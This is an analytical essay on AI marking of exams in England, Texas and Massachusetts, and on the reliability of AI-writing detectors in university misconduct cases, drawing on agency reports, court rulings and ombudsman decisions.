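Williamson gives no figures for the reliability of English markers, but Texas publishes some for its own. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers written answers in reading and language arts, from grade 3 (age eight or nine) to high school. People marked a random sample of the answers without seeing the software's scores. A second person marked a quarter of the short answers in the sample and all of the essays. Averaged over the eight grades, the results were:

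| Type of answer | Two people agreed exactly | Software and people agreed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer worth one point | 94% | 96% |
| Short answer worth two points | 76% | 79% |
| Essay: ideas (0 to 3 points) | 64% | 67% |
| Essay: language conventions (0 to 2 points) | 69% | 70% |

Two people gave different scores for the ideas in an essay more than a third of the time, although they had only four scores to choose from. The software agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. This comparison favours the software a little, because the sample includes answers used to train it and, for short answers, an expert had already corrected some of the human scores.

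The figures also come from short school essays. An A-level question can carry 40 marks, and two examiners will seldom give an answer exactly the same mark. Ofqual accepts that a range of marks can be legitimate for such a question.

Software's agreement with human markers is weaker evidence of good marking than it seems. Dorsey and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, warn that software can closely match human scores while relying on different features of the writing. For example, essay length may predict marks well until students learn to pad their essays.

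### Reasons that depend on accuracy

Several of Ofqual's concerns are about wrong or unstable marks. A large language model can give the same essay different marks on different occasions, even on settings meant to prevent this, and its owner can change the model without notice. Replacing a word with a synonym can change the mark. In tests by Lottridge and colleagues, marking engines built on a language model gave more undeserved credit than an older kind of engine to essays with shuffled words and to nonsense in complex language. An exam board could test for all these faults, and better software might not have them.

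Bias is partly a problem of accuracy too, but software could be as accurate as people on average and still be biased. The errors of harsh and lenient examiners partly cancel across the country, whereas software applies the same error to everyone. On one third-grade reading question in Texas, people gave an average of 0.81 points out of two and the software gave 0.91, while the averages of the first and second human readers were almost identical. Extra points for everybody do little harm, but an error of the same size that affected only students who write in a particular dialect would be discrimination.

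Johnson and Zhang (2024) found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, was better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than the essay's score, and that the gap between its marks and human marks varied by ethnic group. The educational researcher Paul Newton argues that the public tolerates random marking errors more readily than biased ones, because exams exist partly to replace nepotism and bribery in distributing opportunities. If so, matching the average accuracy of human markers would not be enough to make AI marking acceptable.

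### Reasons that would remain

Ofqual's requirement for human judgement would exclude software even if it marked as accurately and fairly as people, because Williamson defines academic judgement as one mind's assessment of what another has produced. She thinks current AI lacks the abilities this requires, however closely its marks match an examiner's.

But she accepts that judgement can come before the marking. Examiners use their judgement when they write a multiple-choice question and decide which answer is right, and then any machine can read the answers. The argument for a human marker is therefore much stronger for an essay than for a one-word answer.

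Opacity would also remain a problem. Ofqual requires a mark to take account of all the admissible evidence, and an exam board using a neural network might be unable to show that a mark was based on more than the first half of an essay. Some philosophers say this objection applies a double standard, since nobody can directly inspect an examiner's thinking either. Jocelyn Maclure replies that society does not rely on individual minds alone, but uses training, rules and supervision to correct their failings. This answers the double-standard argument well, but it does not show that a person must give every mark, because an exam board could supervise software too, as Texas does to some extent.

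A student who appeals against a mark wants to know the reason for it. A language model can give one, but Naismith and colleagues warn that its explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the mark. An exam board could solve this by having a person re-mark the script on appeal, even if no person marked it the first time. Williamson mentions appeals only in passing, though the opacity of AI marking would affect students most when they appeal.

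Public trust is a reason for caution even if AI marks accurately, because a grade is useful only while universities and employers trust it. Students currently expect an expert to read their work. Many people reacted strongly when England changed its grading arrangements during the pandemic, including through an algorithm. Attitudes may soften as people get used to AI, so public trust is more a reason to delay AI marking than to rule it out.

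The most durable reason to keep human examiners may be that replacing them would erode expertise. Many examiners are teachers who mark in the summer and take what they learn back to their classrooms. If software replaced them, fewer people would be able to judge whether its marks were right or to take over if it failed. Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators. It gets worse as the software improves, because people have less marking to do.

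### AI as a check on human markers

Ofqual welcomes the use of AI to train markers and check their work. In one arrangement Williamson describes, a person and the software mark the same script separately. If the two marks differ by more than a set amount, a second person reads the script. The software can also show that a marker is consistently harsh, so the exam board can retrain them.

If a tenth of scripts went to a second person, the exam board would need 1.1 human readings per script, compared with about one today and two under full double marking. This costs more than the present system, but it checks every script, while most now get no check. The first marker never sees the AI's mark and so cannot defer to it. If the marker and the software make the same mistake, though, nobody will notice. The second person must also be willing to overrule either the first marker or the software.

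Even this modest use would be difficult in England. Most students write their exams by hand, and software that transcribes handwriting may correct spelling mistakes that a marker should penalise. Exam boards also write new questions for each session and rarely try them out first, so there are usually no earlier answers to train the marking software on.

### How an answer reaches a person in Texas

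Texas tries out its questions beforehand because there are no earlier answers for its scoring engine to learn from. According to the Texas Tribune (2024), the state collected 3,000 answers that people had marked in two rounds, and the engine learned to predict the scores those people gave. The engine is built for this task and is not a chatbot. The state hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

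The engine scores every answer first, and some answers then go to people. If a person marks an answer, that score replaces the engine's. For spring 2024, Texas Education Agency reports 9.69 million written answers in reading and language arts:

| Why the answer went to a person | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.93 million | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer | 0.22 million | 2.3% |
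| Low confidence | 1.59 million | 16.4% |
| Total | 2.74 million | 28.2% |

An answer counts as unusual if, for example, it contains many words that are new to the engine, or if it is a very short essay that receives more than the minimum score. Unusual answers go to expert markers.

A second model measures confidence by estimating how likely the engine's score is to match a person's. The 10% of answers with the lowest estimates go to people. The actual share was higher because Texas used two versions of the engine, and either could send an answer to a person. After the tests closed, the state's contractor retrained the engine on part of that spring's random sample and rescored every answer.

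Retraining deals with one of Williamson's worries, that software trained only once would keep applying an old standard as teaching and students changed. In Texas, people in effect reset the standard each spring, although they mark only a minority of the answers.

The confidence check finds answers that the engine probably scored wrongly, but it misses errors made with high confidence. The random sample has to catch those, and it protects few students. If the engine gives a good essay a zero with high confidence, the chance that a person will read it is about one in ten.

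The confidence check may also be poor at recognising short answers that people find hard to mark, because the short-answer data behind it consisted mostly of answers on which two people had agreed.

### Essays that nobody samples

Some answers receive a zero automatically and never go to a person. They include blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mainly in Spanish, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays in which at least 80% of the text matches the reading passage or the instructions. In spring 2024 these made up about 10% of essays, or roughly 320,000. In grade 3 they made up almost 16%.

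Most of these zeros are surely right, and no marker needs to read a blank page. But about 126,000 essays received a zero for copying, and some may be by children who quoted a long passage and then added a good point of their own. Even the random sample appears to leave these essays out. It covered 9.0% of all essays instead of the intended 10%, and only 8.5% in grade 3, where automatic zeros were most common. Texas could check the rule at little cost by having people read 400 of the essays that received a zero for copying. If none deserved a point, the true rate of wrongful zeros would probably be below 1%.

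The number of zeros has caused an argument about the engine. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, reports that about eight in ten written answers in English II received a zero in one autumn round, compared with about a quarter in a spring round marked by people. The state points out that many students who take the autumn test are retaking it, which could explain much of the difference. The best way to find out would be for people to mark a random sample of the autumn answers without seeing the scores.

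### When a district asks for another score

Schools in Texas can ask for a person to rescore a test. The Dallas school district requested this for thousands of tests, and about a third of the scores went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. District officials took this as a sign that the automated scoring engine was unreliable. A judge named Brister was not persuaded, and wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine's score matched a person's, but not necessarily which score was right.

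The judge has a point. Two people marking the same essay disagree about its ideas more than a third of the time, so many scores would have changed even if people had given the original scores. Districts also have most reason to query low scores, and a score of zero can only rise. To show that the engine was at fault, Dallas would need to know how often scores rise when people re-mark similar tests that other people marked first.

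A school that asks for a rescore must also pay $50 if the score does not change, according to *STAAR and AI*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for schools. If a district queried 1,000 tests and two-thirds of the scores stayed the same, it would pay about $33,000. The fee discourages frivolous requests, but poor districts may leave more mistakes uncorrected than rich ones as a result. If the school misses the deadline, a higher score still counts for the student but not for the school's official rating.

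### The Massachusetts errors

Massachusetts sends preliminary results of its state tests, the MCAS, to school districts and gives them time to report possible errors. In mid-July 2025, a teacher in Lowell reported a problem. A district official, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, looked at three of the essays. She thought that two scores were off by one or two points and that the third essay, which had received zero out of seven, deserved six, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Essays in the younger grades are scored out of seven, with up to four points for ideas and three for language, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*.

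The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated, scored the affected essays again and re-examined random batches of others. It had resolved the problem by early August. The state education department blamed a temporary technical issue that affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, in 145 districts, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). (The article says that this averages one or two students per district, but the totals work out at nearly ten essays.)

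In its explanation, the department does not say why its own checks missed the fault. In *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, Kang criticises the state for having people look at only 10% of the essays. If that figure is right and the sample was random, people would have seen about 140 of the affected essays, so bad luck does not explain why the checks missed the fault.

A more likely explanation is that the errors were lost among ordinary disagreements. In Texas, the engine and people differed by two points or more on 7% to 13% of essays in each part of the score. If the rate in Massachusetts were 10%, a sample of 75,000 essays would contain about 7,500 large differences. Chance alone could easily change that number by 100 or more, so another 140 would hardly show in the total. Checking each very large gap would reveal them, because a person and an engine should almost never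 give the same essay six and zero. Alternatively, the sample may have come from essays scored before or after the fault occurred.

The teacher had an advantage over any check of a sample of essays, because a teacher knows how a child usually writes. But like an appeal, this kind of check depends on somebody noticing a problem, and it can take a lot of work. ClassCloud, a newsletter about AI in schools, reports that Crocker-Roberge went on to review nearly 1,000 essays herself. At three minutes each, that would take about 50 hours.

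The newsletter also says she found that the AI had deducted points from children who quoted the reading passage without quotation marks. If the AI did this consistently, it was applying a bad rule, and rescoring only the essays affected by the temporary fault would not fix the problem.

### Marking first or editing the AI's mark

In Texas the person marks without seeing the AI's score. Many teachers who use AI will instead read a proposed mark and then decide whether to change it. Williamson expects this to lead to uncritical approval and to anchoring, in which a person's judgement shifts towards the first number he or she sees. She also cites research suggesting that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it themselves, especially when most of what they check is correct.

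Most research on AI marking does not directly test how much instructors change their grades after seeing the AI's. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025), for example, compares human and GPT grades for 70 handwritten exams with six questions each, which shows only how far the two sets of grades differ. Its results also may not apply elsewhere, judging by the title of a newer paper, *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution* (2026).

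A proper test would plant errors in the AI's marks, as the Pakistani trials did with diagnoses, and have other teachers mark the same essays unaided. It would also record how much time the AI saved. The experiments with radiologists, physicians and recruiters suggest that teachers' marks would move towards the AI's, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a school, because teachers often know the student and have more experience of marking essays than most of the American participants had of hiring.

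Suppose a teacher working alone would give the Lowell essay a six. If the teacher sees the AI's zero first and moves halfway towards it, the child gets a three. If the teacher records the six before seeing the AI's score, the six-point gap is plain, and a second person can read the essay.

Small errors are harder to catch. If a teacher would give an essay four out of seven and the AI proposes three, the teacher may well accept three, which may be a reasonable mark. But if the AI marks every student who is still learning English a point too low, teachers could miss the bias, as careful recruiters can. Having teachers mark at least a sample before seeing the AI's marks would help to reveal it.

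Teachers who mark an essay before seeing the AI's mark save no time on the mark itself. Editing the AI's mark may also save less time than teachers hope, because they still have to read the essay to check it properly. Suppose a teacher spends six minutes reading each essay, one deciding on a mark and three writing comments. A class of 30 would then take five hours. An AI mark would save at most half an hour of that, and AI drafts of the comments could save up to an hour and a half, so the teacher could save more than two hours only by spending less time reading.

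### Homework, coursework and final exams

Ofqual's rule covers only the qualifications it regulates, not ordinary homework. Williamson expects AI marks to become more acceptable for low-stakes work and work meant to help students improve. The research she cites mostly supports that distinction. Henkel and colleagues found that GPT-4 could match expert markers on short answers about a reading passage, and suggested using it for low-stakes tasks. Tate and colleagues were more cautious about essays and advised against replacing a teacher's own evaluation with AI.

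A wrong mark on a homework exercise does limited harm because the student can question it the next day, and the teacher will see more of the student's work within a week. A teacher can reasonably edit AI marks on such work, or let the AI mark a quiz and check a few answers. Students should know that they can disagree. Students using one classroom writing tool are told that it does not really understand their writing the way people do, and that it is fine to think it got something wrong.

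A teacher cannot simply enter an AI's mark for coursework that counts towards a GCSE or A level, because the coursework is part of a regulated qualification. In the EU, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will also apply to software that marks such work.

A final exam leaves the least room for correction. The examiner is a stranger who sees the student's work once, and the result can decide a university place within weeks. This justifies paying for a person to mark first, with software as a second check. The Texas arrangement is easier to defend when a test mainly measures school performance than when a student needs the score to graduate, because errors in individual scores partly cancel out in a school's average unless they all run in the same direction.

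## Students accused by AI-writing detectors

Schools and universities also use AI-writing detectors, which score how closely an essay resembles the output of a language model. A high score can lead to a charge of cheating. A teacher, and then often a misconduct panel, has to decide whether the score is right. The essay alone seldom shows which decision is correct, and a mistake can cause an honest student to fail a course.

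### What the score measures

Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism software many universities use, added an AI detector in 2023. According to Turnitin's guide, the detector gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and labels those above a threshold as AI. The teacher sees the percentage of sentences with this label, so a result of 84% does not mean there is an 84% chance that the student cheated. Turnitin shows no number below 20%, to avoid false alarms.

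A plagiarism report is much easier to review than an AI-detection report because it identifies the source, so the teacher can compare the two passages. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) points out that an AI-generated essay often has no close match in any database. The detector highlights sentences, but the teacher has nothing to compare them with. Turnitin also says it cannot always explain individual predictions in simple terms.

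Better software cannot fully solve this. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a perfect detector that knows how likely a person and an AI each are to produce any given text. If half of all essays are AI-written, its average error rate is still

½(1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 if people and AI write identically and 1 if no text could come from both. At 0.9, even the perfect detector would be wrong 5% of the time.

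The same limit applies to a teacher who has only the text. A teacher who knows how the student usually writes has extra information, but seeing a high detector score first may change how a teacher reads the essay.

### How many flags are wrong

The share of flagged students who are innocent depends on how common AI-written essays are. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest work. It flags 400 AI-written essays and 95 honest ones, so 19% of its 495 flags are wrong. It also misses 100 AI-written essays. These figures are invented, as are the others in the table:

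| AI-written essays in 10,000 | Honest work wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 500 | 1% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 500 | 5% | 400 | 475 | 54% |

Real rates of AI use may be higher. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, reports that Turnitin found more than 80% AI-written text in 10% of recent Australian submissions, and some AI use in 53.6%. But those figures presumably include the detector's mistakes, and universities may have allowed some of the use.

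At a 1% error rate, a student who submits 30 honest essays over a degree would have about a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if the errors were independent. They probably are not, because a writing style that triggers the detector once may do so again. Fewer honest students would then be flagged, but those students would be flagged repeatedly.

### What tests of detectors have found

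In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, Schnell reports. The rate fell to 11.6% after the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, so AI help made the essays look more human. The detectors relied partly on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often use familiar words and constructions.

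Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, still relies on the 2023 figure to argue against detectors in British universities, but later tests have had more mixed results. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a language model rewrote abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

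The detectors often identified the AI's wording, but they could not show whose ideas the abstract contained. A student whose university permits AI for language help could therefore be accused despite following the rules. The experiment may exaggerate this risk, because the model's instructions went beyond correcting grammar and because abstracts are not student essays. Karr and colleagues also found that software for disguising AI text defeated both detectors almost every time. A student who cheats and uses such software may therefore be less likely to be accused than an honest student who asked AI for help with English.

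*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports few false alarms from the same two detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. The false-alarm rate was much higher when the researchers counted the label "mixed" as AI use too.

Detectors differ widely in how often they wrongly flag human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written between 2018 and 2022. The share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Editing by human professionals raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others. The study did not include the main commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

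Turnitin says its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents, and that it tests every update on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT's release. Even if this is right, the rate could be much higher for a small group of students. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of essays by one student in 50 and 0.5% of everyone else's, its overall rate would still be about 0.9%.

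### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described by the Australian broadcaster ABC in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university calls these figures "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents that the ABC obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

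Students told the ABC that they had to prove their innocence. Integrity officers asked for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories. ACU says it no longer does this. One paramedic student, whose essay had an AI-detection score of 84%, submitted dozens of pages of evidence. When the student asked for the university's additional evidence, it sent the same essay without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her. During that time her transcript said "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she missed out on a graduate job.

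ACU dismissed a quarter of referrals, but that share doesn't measure how often the detector was wrong, because some of those students may have cheated without leaving enough evidence and some of the students ACU punished may have been innocent. ACU says that only about half of its confirmed breaches involved AI. If 90% of referrals were about AI, an AI referral was only a ninth as likely as any other referral to end in a confirmed breach of the same kind. That would suggest that many of the AI accusations were weak, but ACU disputes the 90% figure.

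ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. Internal documents show that the university had known about the detector's problems for more than a year.

### What a misconduct panel has to do

Students in England and Wales can complain about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university, which must show that misconduct is more likely than not. The university should give the student all the evidence, including the detector's report, and explain why it suspected misconduct. The panel should understand the software's limits, weigh the score against other evidence, and consider whether its assumptions are biased against disabled students or those whose first language is not English.

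In July 2025 the OIA published six case summaries, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. In one, from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed only that the student had used Google to find synonyms. The panel had not looked at notes or drafts, although the university's procedures required it to ask for them, and had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA told the university to reconsider the AI charge, but accepted its finding that the student had received too much help from another person.

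In another case, a panel looked beyond the detector's score. It read an autistic student's essay and compared it with the student's other work, but it did not share all of that work with the student or properly consider the student's planning notes. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, and the university then found no misconduct. The same detector had wrongly flagged an earlier essay by this student.

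The OIA upheld a university's finding against a student who had admitted in an oral examination to using AI for a dissertation without declaring it. The university had also considered the student's draft notes and responses to the allegations.

The OIA mainly checks whether a panel considered the evidence and gave reasons, much as the Amsterdam court asked Uber what its reviewers had done. A careful panel can do both and still reach the wrong conclusion. The OIA still receives few complaints about AI, but it suggests that students with light penalties may not bother to complain.

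A New York court took a similar approach in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (January 2026), when Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled a finding against an autistic first-year student whose essay had a Turnitin score of 100%. His professor had later emailed him advice on contesting the finding, and the judge thought this undermined the accusation. The officer who issued the finding had also decided the appeal, and had ignored results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written. The disagreement between detectors was a reason to investigate further, though the other two results were not strong evidence either. The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin is reliable, and Adelphi defended it as "reliable, accurate and an important tool", according to Newsday.

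The *Advisory* from Mount Royal University in Canada argues that a detector score cannot show that misconduct is more likely than not. A score apparently could in the main invented example, where 81% of the flagged essays were AI-written. But a real panel does not know the true rate of AI use or the detector's error rate for students like the accused. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged 5% of honest work, only 46% of its flags would be right. Even at 81%, a university that punished every flagged student would punish 95 innocent students.

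### Evidence beyond the score

Turnitin says that the percentage "should not be used as the sole basis for action". A reviewer must add evidence that is independent of the score. Running the essay through the same detector again adds almost nothing, just as recounting a worker's absences does not show that the leave was approved.

Drafts and a document's version history can show an argument developing over days. Supervised computer tests can also record keystrokes, and Hao describes evidence that pauses and revisions help distinguish composing from copying. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of honest students and 10% of those who used AI can produce a convincing version history. Reviewers who clear everyone with such a history would correct 76 of the 95 wrong flags and mistakenly clear 40 of the 400 flagged essays that were AI-written. Of the 379 remaining flags, 19 (5%) would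 be wrong.

Those 19 students may have written in one sitting or failed to save their drafts, so a missing draft history does not prove guilt. Universities can make draft histories more useful as evidence by telling students beforehand to keep their drafts. This also intrudes less on students' privacy than demanding search histories afterwards.

In an oral examination, the reviewer can ask a new question when an answer is unclear, which Schnell notes is impossible with a finished text. But the examination tests what the student understands, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote the essay. Students may forget details after several months, and anxiety or limited spoken English can make an honest student sound unconvincing. The OIA upheld the complaint in another case, where the university had relied on the oral examination alone and never asked how the student had worked on the assignment.

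Whether a cited article exists is one of the few things a reviewer can check from the text. A reference to an article that can't be found is a good reason for suspicion, but the student may have recorded a real source incorrectly. One postgraduate supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts of the essay. The university rejected this evidence without giving reasons, and offered to reconsider after the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) questioned the lack of reasons.

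### Using a score to start a conversation

The best argument for detectors is that they can help a teacher decide which students to talk to. Turnitin's product chief, Annie Chechitelli, recommended using them this way in THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), and acknowledged that every false alarm involves a real student. UW-Superior's *Canvas*, a guide for university teachers, advises them to admit first that the score may be wrong, then discuss how the student wrote the essay. The student may have used a writing tool without realising that it contained AI.

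It is reasonable to use an imperfect detector to choose which students to talk to. In the main example, talking to every flagged student for 15 minutes would take about 124 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for the students who wrote all 10,000 essays. An honest student who was wrongly flagged would lose 15 minutes and have some worry. Without a detector, teachers would still suspect some students, based on their own impressions of the prose.

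But the conversation has to come before a formal charge, and the university should not withhold results while it takes place. UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, describes a student who had to attend a misconduct hearing that lasted about five minutes. The panel asked only why the writing might have been flagged as AI-generated, acknowledged that the technology was unreliable, and dropped the allegation a week later. An informal conversation could have achieved the same result.

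### Changing the assessment

Some universities have stopped using AI detectors. Aformeziem reports that Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia did the same in January 2026. He wants universities to use staged submissions and oral defences instead, so that teachers see how the work develops. The University of Sydney's "two-lane" system allows AI in some assessments. Danny Liu, who helped develop it, told the ABC that the aim is to verify whether students are learning, not whether they are cheating.

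Switching off the detector without changing the assignment leaves the teacher just as uncertain about who wrote the work. But changing the assignment costs money. A 15-minute oral examination for each of 300 students takes 75 hours, not counting preparation or appeals. Charles Knight, commenting on Aformeziem's article, says that universities keep take-home essays because they are cheap, and that asking for notes and other documentation does not make them secure. Aformeziem accepts that redesign is expensive but thinks that relying on detectors is unsustainable.

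Universities could reserve supervised or oral assessment for the work that counts most towards a degree, and use take-home essays mainly for practice and feedback, where an undetected AI essay does less damage and a teacher has less reason to accuse a student.
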